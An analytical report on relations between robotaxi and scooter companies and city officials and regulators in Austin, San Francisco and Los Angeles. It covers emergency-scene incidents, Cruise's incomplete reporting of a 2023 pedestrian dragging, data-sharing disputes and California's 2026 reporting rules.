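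Zipline's contact with the government went even further in Rwanda, because the government was its customer. A customer can specify what it wants, learn from every delivery and stop paying if the service is bad, so the company has strong reasons to respond to it. But the arrangement also gives the government a stake in the company's success, so a resident with a complaint has to take it to a body that depends on the deliveries. Few US cities have a comparable relationship with Amazon or Wing, whose customers are households and shops.

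### The ambulance on West Sixth Street

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at a bar in downtown Austin. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped in the street and blocked an ambulance, which had to find another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within about two minutes of arriving. City officials said the delay did not significantly affect the emergency response.

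This is the best evidence from Austin that training and stop procedures work. Jay Blazek Crossley of Farm & City, a group that campaigns for safer streets, told The Texas Tribune that the system allowing an officer to get in and move the car had not existed four years earlier. Without it, the car might have stayed until a Waymo employee or a tow truck arrived.

The incident also showed a weakness in the plan for keeping cars away. Police and paramedics reached the shooting within 57 seconds, so a car already nearby had almost no time to leave. Waymo has since expanded its zones for serious events to match or exceed what the city asks for, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. The larger zones should keep more cars from driving in, but they can't remove one that is already stuck.

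Waymo kept its working contacts after the incident, but its relations with elected officials got worse. On 11 March, five council members invited the company to a public meeting about the incident (Qadri, *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Waymo declined, saying it had already answered all questions in private briefings with the five members' offices and more than 15 city officials (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Zo Qadri, whose council district includes the bar, said the company's decision would "speak for itself" if it stayed away.

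Waymo reasonably argued that a public meeting is a poor place to work through technical details, especially confidential ones. But council members also have to show voters that someone is accountable for the cars, and a confidential briefing does not do that. A company can have good relations with the staff who handle incidents and still fall out with the politicians above them. It may even be tempted to treat its relationship with the staff as a substitute for one with the politicians.

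At the meeting, first responders said that automated vehicles had driven into flooded roads and train barricades and had ignored officers directing traffic (Texas Public Radio, *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies*, 2026). Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, said the department had offered to set up hose lines, intersections and hand signals so that Waymo could practise with its cars, but "they have yet to take us up on that." Waymo had already held sessions to teach firefighters about its cars. The department now wanted the company to train the cars to respond to firefighters, which is much more work for its engineers.

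### When the fleet grows or the car changes

Most of the problems that matter later appear only once many cars are on the road. In Austin, for example, the school district issued Waymo 25 tickets between August 2025 and early March 2026 for illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo paid each one on time, but when district officials met with the company in November, it initially rejected their view that the cars threatened students and refused to pause service during pickup and drop-off hours.

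Waymo updated its software that month, collected data on the district's buses in December and issued a recall, but the violations continued. According to The Austin Chronicle, the district wrote that the updates were "not working as intended nor as quickly as required". Waymo talked to the district, sent engineers to its buses and paid its fines, so by most measures it cooperated. But the district did not get the one thing it wanted in the meantime, a pause of a few hours a day. Early contact had given the district a way to ask for the pause, but it gave Waymo no reason to accept a costly request.

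The city had documented 230 incidents by early March 2026, and Planning Magazine later reported a total of 296. This total is harder to interpret because the fleets also grew, the city does not validate the reports, and people who know about the reporting system may use it more. A rising count could even mean that contact between crews and the city is working.

Robotaxis also had trouble at emergency scenes outside Austin. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal vehicle safety agency, gave robotaxi companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix it. He wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). By then, Waymo had worked with first responders for eight years. Training evidently helps crews deal with a car that doesn't respond correctly to flares or flashing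 lights, but the company still has to fix the car.

Texas has made part of early engagement compulsory by requiring companies to file first-responder plans. By late February 2026, three months before the authorization rules took effect, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page already listed 18 plans, including Tesla's and Waymo's. The requirement helps crews, but it makes a plan less useful as a sign of a careful company. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and that 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones would write a plan voluntarily. A city that receives a voluntary plan can then be 75% confident that the company is careful. Once every company has to file one, receiving a plan leaves the city's confidence at 50%. The city would learn more from whether a company does things the law does not require, such as accepting Holmes's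 offer to practise with hose lines.

A new vehicle can also undo a procedure that both sides have already agreed on. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets, The Texas Tribune reported. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer can't drive one away as the officer did on West Sixth Street. Just over a week later, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* that Texas firefighters wanted federal regulators to require steering wheels in self-driving cars.

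Austin's first responders had "recently completed" training on the Cybercab by 30 September, according to *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026). The cars had launched nearly four weeks before that date, so at least some of the training may have taken place after they began carrying passengers. Tesla had been talking to the city for more than two years by then, so the timing is hard to blame on a lack of contacts.

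Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, talked to the city's working group before opening its service to the public. McElearney told Axios Austin that the group had raised concerns about how first responders would take control of the vehicle in an emergency. By then, Zoox had already designed the car. A fire department that meets a company a few months before launch can still influence its routes, exclusion zones and phone line, but to influence whether the car has a steering wheel, it would have to be involved years earlier or persuade a federal regulator to require one.

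## Sharing data and reporting incidents

Training and phone numbers let firefighters reach a company, but they don't determine what the company will tell officials after one of its cars hurts someone, or whether it will share figures that a city could use to justify stricter rules. Disputes over "data" often mix up three flows of information, and a company may allow one while refusing another.

| Flow | Examples | Who benefits | What the company risks |
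|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A crash, a near miss, a car stalled in front of a fire engine | Regulators looking for dangerous faults, injured people, other companies whose cars may have the same fault | Fines, suspension, lawsuits, bad publicity |
| Routine operating data | Miles driven, where trips start and end | City planners, researchers, companies with good safety records | Trade secrets, passengers' privacy, evidence for fees or fleet caps |
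| Live contact in an emergency | A staffed phone line, a message telling cars to avoid a street | Emergency crews and the people waiting for them | The cost of staff, blame for slow answers |

Live contact should be the easiest of these to agree on, because both sides want a stopped car moved and a phone call reveals few trade secrets. It can still fail if too few people are available to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and that one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

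Incident reports are harder to agree on because they require a company to supply evidence against itself.

### When an honest report pays

A company that knows about an incident can report it or stay silent. Reporting has a cost, such as a fine, bad publicity or a weaker position in court. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. If that happens, the company pays the penalty for concealment, which here means everything it would then lose, including any fine for the incident itself. A company that cares only about money will report when

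cost of disclosure < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

Suppose a robotaxi nearly hits a cyclist. Reporting the incident would cost the company $20,000. Hiding it would cost $100,000 if the city found out, which has a 30% chance of happening. Hiding it would therefore cost $30,000 on average, so the company reports it. If the city raised its fine so that reporting cost $40,000, but changed nothing else, hiding the incident would be cheaper.

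Making honest reports more expensive can greatly reduce the number of incidents the city knows about. Suppose the company has 100 incidents a year, and the chance that the city discovers each one by itself is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When an honest report costs $20,000, the company reports the 80 incidents with a chance above 20%. When it costs $40,000, the company reports only 60. Including the unreported incidents that the city discovers, the number it knows about falls from 82 to 68. The city would discover only about six of the 20 incidents that the company no longer reports.

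Fines for incidents also give the company a reason to prevent them, so they shouldn't necessarily be low. If the city doubled both penalties, the company would still report 80 incidents. But the penalty for concealment has a limit, because a regulator can't do much more to a company than shut it down. Once the penalty reaches that limit, punishing honestly reported incidents more heavily can only reduce reporting. Slow detection makes this worse, as it does in the enforcement game.

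A regulator can also make it less risky for companies to report incidents honestly. Aviation's incident reporting systems emphasise non-punitive reporting, and competing companies learn from each other's incidents. This approach probably suits near misses better than injuries, because injured people reasonably expect somebody to be held responsible.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, according to Fortune (2024) and federal prosecutors. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

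Cruise told the federal vehicle safety agency about the collision the next day, but it left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, gives this sequence:

1. In a video call on the morning of 3 October, Cruise employees summarised the collision without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical difficulties stopped the relevant part from playing.
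2. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. It omitted the dragging.
3. The same day, Cruise gave the agency a copy of the video that showed it.
4. Ten days after the collision, Cruise filed another report and still did not correct the written account.

A later 30-day report did mention the dragging, as Bryant Walker Smith (2024), who studies the law of automated driving, points out.

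State officials had a similar complaint. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. One of its reasons, according to a company statement reposted by TipRanks, was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting on the morning after the collision. The California State Assembly refers to claims that when Cruise showed officials the video, it paused it before the dragging began, while Cruise maintained that it had played, or tried to play, the full 45 seconds. But Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging, even when a poor connection kept officials from seeing it (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*).

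Deliberate concealment would have been very risky for Cruise, because it had given the federal agency the video, which made discovery almost certain, and it could lose its permit. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings. It found instead that company leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the initial collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

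That explanation is plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. The law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and Smith observes that the firm documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. Cruise also later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the federal agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge makes it hard to blame the whole affair on a bad video connection, although it doesn't directly contradict the law firm's conclusion because it concerned the written report rather than the briefings.

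Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years. They gave Cruise credit for cooperating after its concealment came to light, by publishing its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and making witnesses available.

The fine was small compared with the company's other losses. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise never regained its California permit to operate without a driver. In late 2024, GM announced it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 the company confirmed the robotaxi service would not return. GM kept the technology for the driver-assistance system in its cars.

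Cruise's failure to mention the dragging was only part of the reason for these consequences. The collision revealed a serious fault that might have justified a suspension even if Cruise had described it perfectly. Cruise was also already in trouble because, in August 2023, its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal options then were to suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead.

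A voluntary arrangement like that requires the regulator to trust much of what the company tells it, and after 3 October the DMV had good reason not to trust Cruise. The omission may have mattered most because it ruled out another negotiated remedy when Cruise needed one.

### Los Angeles and the scooters

In Los Angeles, the demand for data caused the conflict. Companies began renting out electric scooters in the city in 2017, and the scooters soon cluttered the pavements. The city created a permit scheme in 2018 and issued permits in March 2019. The city's transport department counted eight operators and as many as 17,700 vehicles on the streets at the scheme's peak (LADOT, 2020).

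Every operator had to send the city the start and end point of each trip in real time, and the route within 24 hours, in a common format called the Mobility Data Specification. The data did not include riders' names. Marcel Porras, an official in the transport department, told LAist that the city could now see for itself where companies were putting scooters and where the problems were.

Uber refused to send live data from its scooter and bike subsidiary, Jump. It argued that tracking individual trips endangered riders' privacy and offered aggregated data instead. After months of failed attempts at compromise, the city suspended Jump's permit in autumn 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), Uber called the suspension "patently unfair and improper" and threatened to sue, though customers could still rent Jump's vehicles while the company appealed.

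A hearing officer upheld the suspension on 11 February 2020 (Brasuell, 2020, *L.A. Wins Round One in Battle With Uber Over Privacy and Data*). He found that Uber had offered no evidence of anyone using the data to identify riders, but he also found flaws in the city's argument (Smart Cities Dive). Uber said it would appeal again. It also sued the city, arguing that the data would not help with transport planning and was good only for "surveillance" (IAPP).

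The main court rulings came in a separate case that two riders brought in June 2020. They argued that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the US Constitution. In their complaint, they said the system located scooters to within about a centimetre, and they cited research in which programmers could identify half the people in a dataset from two random points per person. The trial court dismissed the case in February 2021.

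The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022). It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people can't reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to somebody else. Riders choose to give a scooter company their location each time they rent. The court distinguished this from an earlier Supreme Court case about mobile phones, which track one person almost continuously and without any deliberate act by the owner. A scooter usually passes to a new rider after each trip.

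The ruling established only that the city's demand did not violate these riders' constitutional rights, not that the city needed such detailed data or was wise to collect it. Civil liberties lawyers represented the rider who appealed, so the privacy concern was more than a corporate excuse. But Uber had other reasons to resist. The common format would make the rule easy for other cities to copy, and a city that could track scooters might later want to track ride-hailing cars.

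A city spokeswoman said that every other company with a permit was following the rules, so the rules alone can't explain the fight with Uber. The others didn't necessarily trust the city more. A company that rents out only scooters can't easily leave Los Angeles, but Uber could lose its scooters there and still have its much larger ride-hailing business.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

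Robotaxi companies also cite privacy when they refuse to share data, but people who work with the data tend to give a different reason. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023. Six worked for established carmakers or their suppliers, and six, including a university professor, worked in specialised automated driving. The interviews covered how participants used records of crashes and near misses, and why they did or didn't share them.

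The participants thought that privacy and technical difficulties were manageable. Most already blurred faces, for example. They also saw the benefits of sharing. One thought it made little economic sense for so many companies to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Their main worry was that crash data would reveal how their companies designed their cars. A competitor might be able to work out:

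- what the company counts as a dangerous event
- how it builds and trains its machine-learning models
- where its cars are most likely to fail
- who might be legally liable when they do

Companies also spend heavily on making the data useful. One participant described a team of 600 to 700 people who labelled it. Another called data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution would reach the market first.

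The sample is small, and Sandhaus and colleagues recruited it through personal contacts, so it may overrepresent people unusually willing to talk. Most participants were engineers and researchers, and the lawyers and government-relations staff who decide what to tell a city might have talked more about fines and lawsuits.

The findings explain some refusals much better than others. Raw sensor recordings may well reveal how a car works, but a monthly mileage total probably would not. A company that withholds mileage from a city is more likely to be worried about how the city will use it, for example to calculate an unflattering crash rate or set a tax per mile.

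Some participants were more willing to share data with universities, since doing so could improve a company's reputation while exposing less to competitors. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes that companies share data through a trusted body, modelled on an aviation programme that pools safety information. The paper argues that companies testing cars on public roads are in effect experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. Public authorities can consent on those people's behalf, but only if the companies keep the authorities properly informed.

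A trusted body could also help with the problem that public records laws may let reporters and competitors obtain what a company tells a city, even if the city is discreet. Tesla, for example, objected to the release of its messages with Austin. Companies may put less in writing if a city releases everything, but withholding everything would force residents to take both the company and the city on trust.

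### What California has required since 2026

California's earlier rules left large gaps. A company with a permit for commercial service did not have to send crash reports to the DMV, although companies did so anyway. Nor did it have to report stalled cars, which the DMV learned about only from social media and the news. On 28 April 2026, the state adopted new rules, which it described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as the most comprehensive in the country. The text of the commercial rules, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, covers all three flows of information. For robotaxis, the main requirements are:

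- **Crashes.** Companies must send the DMV the full crash report that they file with the federal government, and must continue even if the federal requirement ends. The DMV can also ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash.
- **Stalled cars.** A quarterly report must list each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away. It must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
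- **Mileage.** Companies must report each car's driverless miles every quarter.
- **Emergencies.** Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials close an area to robotaxis, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it.
- **Questions from the DMV.** The department can demand information about particular incidents. It can suspend a company's permit for failing to answer or for giving misleading information.

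The mileage reports make it possible to compare companies' crashes per mile. Buckley and colleagues found that nobody had made this comparison with the federal data. California also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which recorded when a test driver took over or the software switched itself off. Companies must now report system failures and hard braking during testing instead.

The rules make concealment riskier and some honest reports less damaging. The power to demand video and sensor data raises the chance of discovery, and the power to suspend a permit over a misleading answer raises the penalty for concealment. The DMV can also now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, so a company that admits to a fault on wet roads might lose permission to drive in the rain rather than its whole permit. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was one such partial restriction.

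The rules on traffic violations are weaker. Since July, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break the law can issue a "notice of noncompliance". After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly points out that police don't have to send the DMV their own copy, so the department may not know when a notice is missing. A company could withhold one with little chance of being caught. Officers already have to send the DMV a copy when they issue a notice without stopping the car. Extending this requirement to traffic stops would fix most of this problem.

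The notices carry no set fine either. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He saw some validity in the argument that keeping a tally of the notices could be enough. If so, the missing copies matter more than the missing fines, because the tally, which companies help to keep, has to be complete.

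Robotaxi companies send their quarterly reports to the DMV rather than to cities. San Francisco's fire department can now clear robotaxis from a block with a fire in minutes, but the city still depends on the state for an official count of how often the vehicles obstructed firefighters.

### Building trust without arming an opponent

A company can't tell in advance whether a city will use its records to plan pickup zones or to argue for a cap on the fleet. Sharing is therefore easier when the permit limits how the city can use the records, how long it can keep them and who else can see them.

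Los Angeles could have asked for less data. Weekly totals by neighbourhood would have been enough to show where people used scooters. The city did need exact locations to find a scooter blocking a pavement, but a parked scooter's location reveals much less about a rider than the route of a trip does. Uber might still have refused, but its privacy argument would have been weaker.

Data also build more trust when the city can check them. Suppose 50 of a company's cars stall in one quarter and the company reports only 40. Even if the city's complaint line independently records only one stall in five, it has about an 89% chance of recording at least one of the ten unreported stalls, because the chance of missing them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In practice the chance of catching the company would be lower, because a dishonest company would hide the stalls that nobody was likely to see. An honest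 company benefits from the comparison, since each match gives the city a reason to believe the rest of its figures.

A company earns the most trust by volunteering information that hurts it. If Cruise had opened the meetings on 3 October by describing the dragging, officials would have learned that the company would tell them bad news even when the video failed. Figures that make a company look good don't have this effect, because a dishonest company would share them too.

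Protected reporting, perhaps through a university or another trusted body, suits near misses best, because the regulator may otherwise never hear about them. When someone is seriously injured, a fast and complete report matters more than protecting the company. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road in Austin until 26 October 2023, more than three weeks after the collision in San Francisco, and Austin had no power to find out what had happened under the car.

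## Costs that fall on city streets and emergency services

One explanation for conflict is that a service benefits its riders and the company, while city agencies deal with blocked streets, delayed fire engines and extra staff time that nobody compensates them for. When a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, for example, the crew loses time even if the company reports the incident honestly to the regulator. If this explanation is right, relations should worsen when these problems grow and improve when they shrink, even if permit law stays the same.

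For years California left cities to bear these costs. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) complained on behalf of the state's cities that robotaxi companies had no duty to send anyone when one of their cars crashed or blocked a street.

A company might not voluntarily send anyone to retrieve its stuck cars. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra retrieval crew would cost the company $500,000 a year. The crew would save the company $200,000 by returning cars to work sooner, and would save the city $600,000 in firefighters' time, police time and bus delays. The combined savings exceed the cost of the crew, but the company would lose $300,000 by hiring it. The company would hire the crew only if the city could otherwise charge it for at least half of the $600,000.

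### Crash rates and blocked streets

Waymo often answers criticism by citing its crash record. In September 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles.

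The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo crashed far less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. That is a good reason not to trust the exact percentage, but the errors would have to be very large to erase a more than threefold difference.

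In a filing with the state, San Francisco (2023) cited 55 written reports from firefighters that driverless cars had interfered with emergency work. It also cited almost 600 street incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, including unexpected stops and erratic driving.

| | Crashes | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | Collisions, adjusted for miles driven | Cars that get in the way, whether or not they hit anything |
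| Main figures | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Waymo's analysis); 68% fewer crashes (IIHS) | 55 fire department reports by August 2023; almost 600 street incidents in a year; 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the December 2025 power cut |
| Human drivers for comparison | Yes | No |
| Who mainly bears the cost | People in the crash | Emergency crews, dispatchers, transit passengers and the people waiting for help |

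A robotaxi that freezes outside a fire station can block fire engines without adding to the company's crash rate. Some of the caution that prevents crashes may even cause obstruction, since stopping is a safe response to most unexpected situations but not when a fire engine needs the space. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described fire engines coming nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the sirens and stopped, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

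The city's case is weakened by its failure to compare robotaxis with human drivers, whose double-parked vans also block fire engines. The fire department answered that a human driver responds to directions immediately, while a crew may first have to reach a robotaxi company by phone.

Cities also benefit from safer cars. Waymo's figures amount to 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. If its cars drove 20 million miles a year in San Francisco, and each mile replaced a human-driven one, the city would have about 62 fewer injury crashes a year and its ambulances would have fewer calls. But fire crews will notice a car blocking their way more than a reduction in crashes, so the crash record may be a good argument for allowing robotaxis and still do little to placate the fire department.

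### The state's approval in 2023

California's cities do not issue robotaxi permits, so San Francisco had to make its case to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that authorises passenger services. Waymo applied in December 2022 to run a paid driverless service across the city. In January 2023 San Francisco asked the commission to collect more data and to let the service expand in stages tied to performance.

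By the time the city commented on the commission's draft decision, which came out in May, firefighters had documented 18 cases of interference. By 7 August there were 55. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission that they included cars that:

- blocked the way in or out of a fire station, so that a crew from farther away had to respond
- forced fire engines to back out or drive around the block
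- hit, or nearly hit, firefighters or their equipment
- drove unpredictably into emergency scenes, so that firefighters had to watch the cars as well as the fire

Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Companies did not have to track these incidents, and the city relied on reports from its staff and residents, so it probably missed many.

The two sides also measured delay differently. Waymo counted 58 occasions when it had to send somebody to retrieve a car, with an average response time of 10 minutes. Its count left out cars it moved without sending a team. Ten minutes is reasonable for recovering a broken-down car but far too long for somebody waiting for an ambulance. Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute and that some cars had interfered with crews for 30 minutes. The city added that a train stuck behind a car for 15 minutes could disrupt the transit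 system for hours and affect tens of thousands of passengers.

Another complaint was about staff time. Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said the companies expected firefighters or emergency dispatchers to phone them. Most firefighters don't carry phones when responding to emergencies, and the alternative was to talk to a remote employee through the car's window.

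On 10 August 2023 the commission approved paid driverless service by Waymo and Cruise at all hours, throughout the city and with no limit on the number of cars. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains that both companies could already carry passengers without a driver at any hour, but could not charge them. The firm thought the city would have to explain why fares alone would cause the services to expand.

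The city had a fairly good answer, since fares give a company a reason to add cars and Waymo had more than 100,000 people on its waiting list. San Francisco was therefore fighting mainly over the costs it expected from a larger fleet, and it did not ask for a ban. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, wanted gradual expansion tied to performance benchmarks, according to Axios' *San Francisco city officials want to halt robotaxi expansion* (2023).

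The city attorney, David Chiu, challenged the approval in several stages:

1. On 16 August the city asked the commission to suspend its decision, as the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023) announced the next day.
2. On 11 September it applied for a rehearing. It argued that the commission had used too informal a procedure, neglected its duty to protect public safety and skipped a required environmental review.
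3. On 11 December it sued the commission in a state appeal court, according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues California commission for allowing self-driving vehicle expansion* (2024).
4. It also took the environmental argument to the California Supreme Court, as NAMIC's *San Francisco Suing California to Limit AVs* describes.

Dave Cortese's bill to give cities control over robotaxis failed in 2024, before the appeal court had ruled, Government Technology reported. The supervisors could block Waymo's building plans, however, and in 2023 they unanimously refused to let it convert a warehouse beside its depot into offices and parking. They were partly worried that Waymo would start a delivery service there, but Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* also attributes the refusal to frustration at their lack of power over the cars.

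### The fire department's better year

After the state's approval, Nicholson said the industry no longer had "any incentive to remain at the table", according to Local News Matters (2023). The cost explanation would predict this of a company that cares only about money and has just got everything it asked for, but Waymo turned out to be more cooperative than that.

In September 2023 Luttropp told Understanding AI that he was not convinced the technology was ready for the city's streets. By April 2024 he was much more positive. Firefighters had filed far fewer reports that year, and he praised two changes Waymo had made. Firefighters could now get into the driver's seat and take control more easily, and the department could use a new system to mark off the area around a fire so that the cars would avoid it. He still wanted that system to be more automatic and firefighters to be able to talk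 to Waymo's staff through speakers on the outside of the car, but he said there was "no antagonism" between the department and the company.

Reports may have fallen for reasons other than the cars blocking fewer crews. Luttropp acknowledged that firefighters might be tired of filing reports, which were optional, although he was "pretty confident" that incidents had declined. Cruise had also taken its cars off the streets after the October 2023 collision, so firefighters had one large driverless fleet to report on instead of two. The specific changes Luttropp named that made firefighters' work easier are better evidence than the number of reports.

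Waymo also had reasons to help that were unrelated to city fines. California had just suspended Cruise's permit, so Waymo knew the state could suspend its permit too. Because Waymo planned to stay in San Francisco for years, it also needed to maintain a working relationship with the fire department.

### The power cut and the Fourth of July

Daniel Lurie, who became mayor of San Francisco in January 2025, was friendlier to Waymo than the city had been in 2023. He welcomed its cars onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars, and the city's airport also approved its service (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Lurie saw Waymo as evidence of the city's economic recovery.

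In the December 2025 power cut, Waymo's stalled cars blocked traffic and the city's dispatchers waited on hold. Ordinary calls for help also took up staff time. Police often had to deal with stalled cars, and Waymo asked for welfare checks on passengers who would not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found these and other problems. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

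By the end of the fireworks on 4 July 2026, which drew more than 100,000 people, Waymo cars had stopped in traffic lanes and blocked important streets. Crews had to tow several that ran out of battery. The state's new rules on emergency phone lines had taken effect three days earlier, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Waymo shared the blame with the city's transport agency, which apologised for its own failures that night, when queues for buses stretched half a mile. Uber wrote to the city blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions, but it competes with Waymo for riders in San Francisco and so had an obvious motive to blame it.

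About a week after the gridlock, Lurie still said that he had seen improvements and that the companies were always working with the city. Within days, he wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for state standards on how robotaxis operate during major events and emergencies. He demanded that Waymo "prove it before you deploy it" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). He wanted the company to share more about its operations before, during and after large events and to show that it could respond to breakdowns as they happened.

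He also wanted a working way for emergency crews to take control of the cars. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), his letter cited reports that manual overrides had failed on 4 July. The reported failures must have been especially disappointing to the fire department, because easier manual control was one of the changes Luttropp had praised in 2024.

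Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl, World Cup matches and other large events in the city, and would keep working with city agencies on what it had learned. Some residents wanted robotaxis off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 that this might work for a while, but people such as night-shift janitors and hospital staff still need to get around.

On 28 July, Mayor Lurie joined Representative Kevin Mullin outside a fire station to support Mullin's federal bill on robotaxis and first responders. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, called this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth.

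To address these unpaid costs, city supervisor Connie Chan was preparing a "cost recovery fee" that companies would pay when a car impeded an emergency response or caused a false emergency report. Such a fee could make the retrieval crew in the earlier example worth hiring, but only if it were large enough and the city could show which car had caused the delay.

The state also passed Cortese's bill on emergency response, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September. It requires companies to send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, and to let officials shut down or move a car remotely. Companies can be fined up to $10,000 per car, but only if the car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after such a request, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Cities and counties can also take legal action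 against companies that don't comply.

The law doesn't take effect until July 2028, and its largest fine doesn't cover most of the delays that firefighters complained about. If Waymo still retrieves its cars in about 10 minutes on average, it will rarely reach the 30-minute limit. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) made the opposite objection, that the bill imposed rigid rules where the state should regulate performance. A standard that set how quickly a company must clear the road but let it choose the method might have satisfied both sides better.

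### The freeway order

On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on the Route 101 freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

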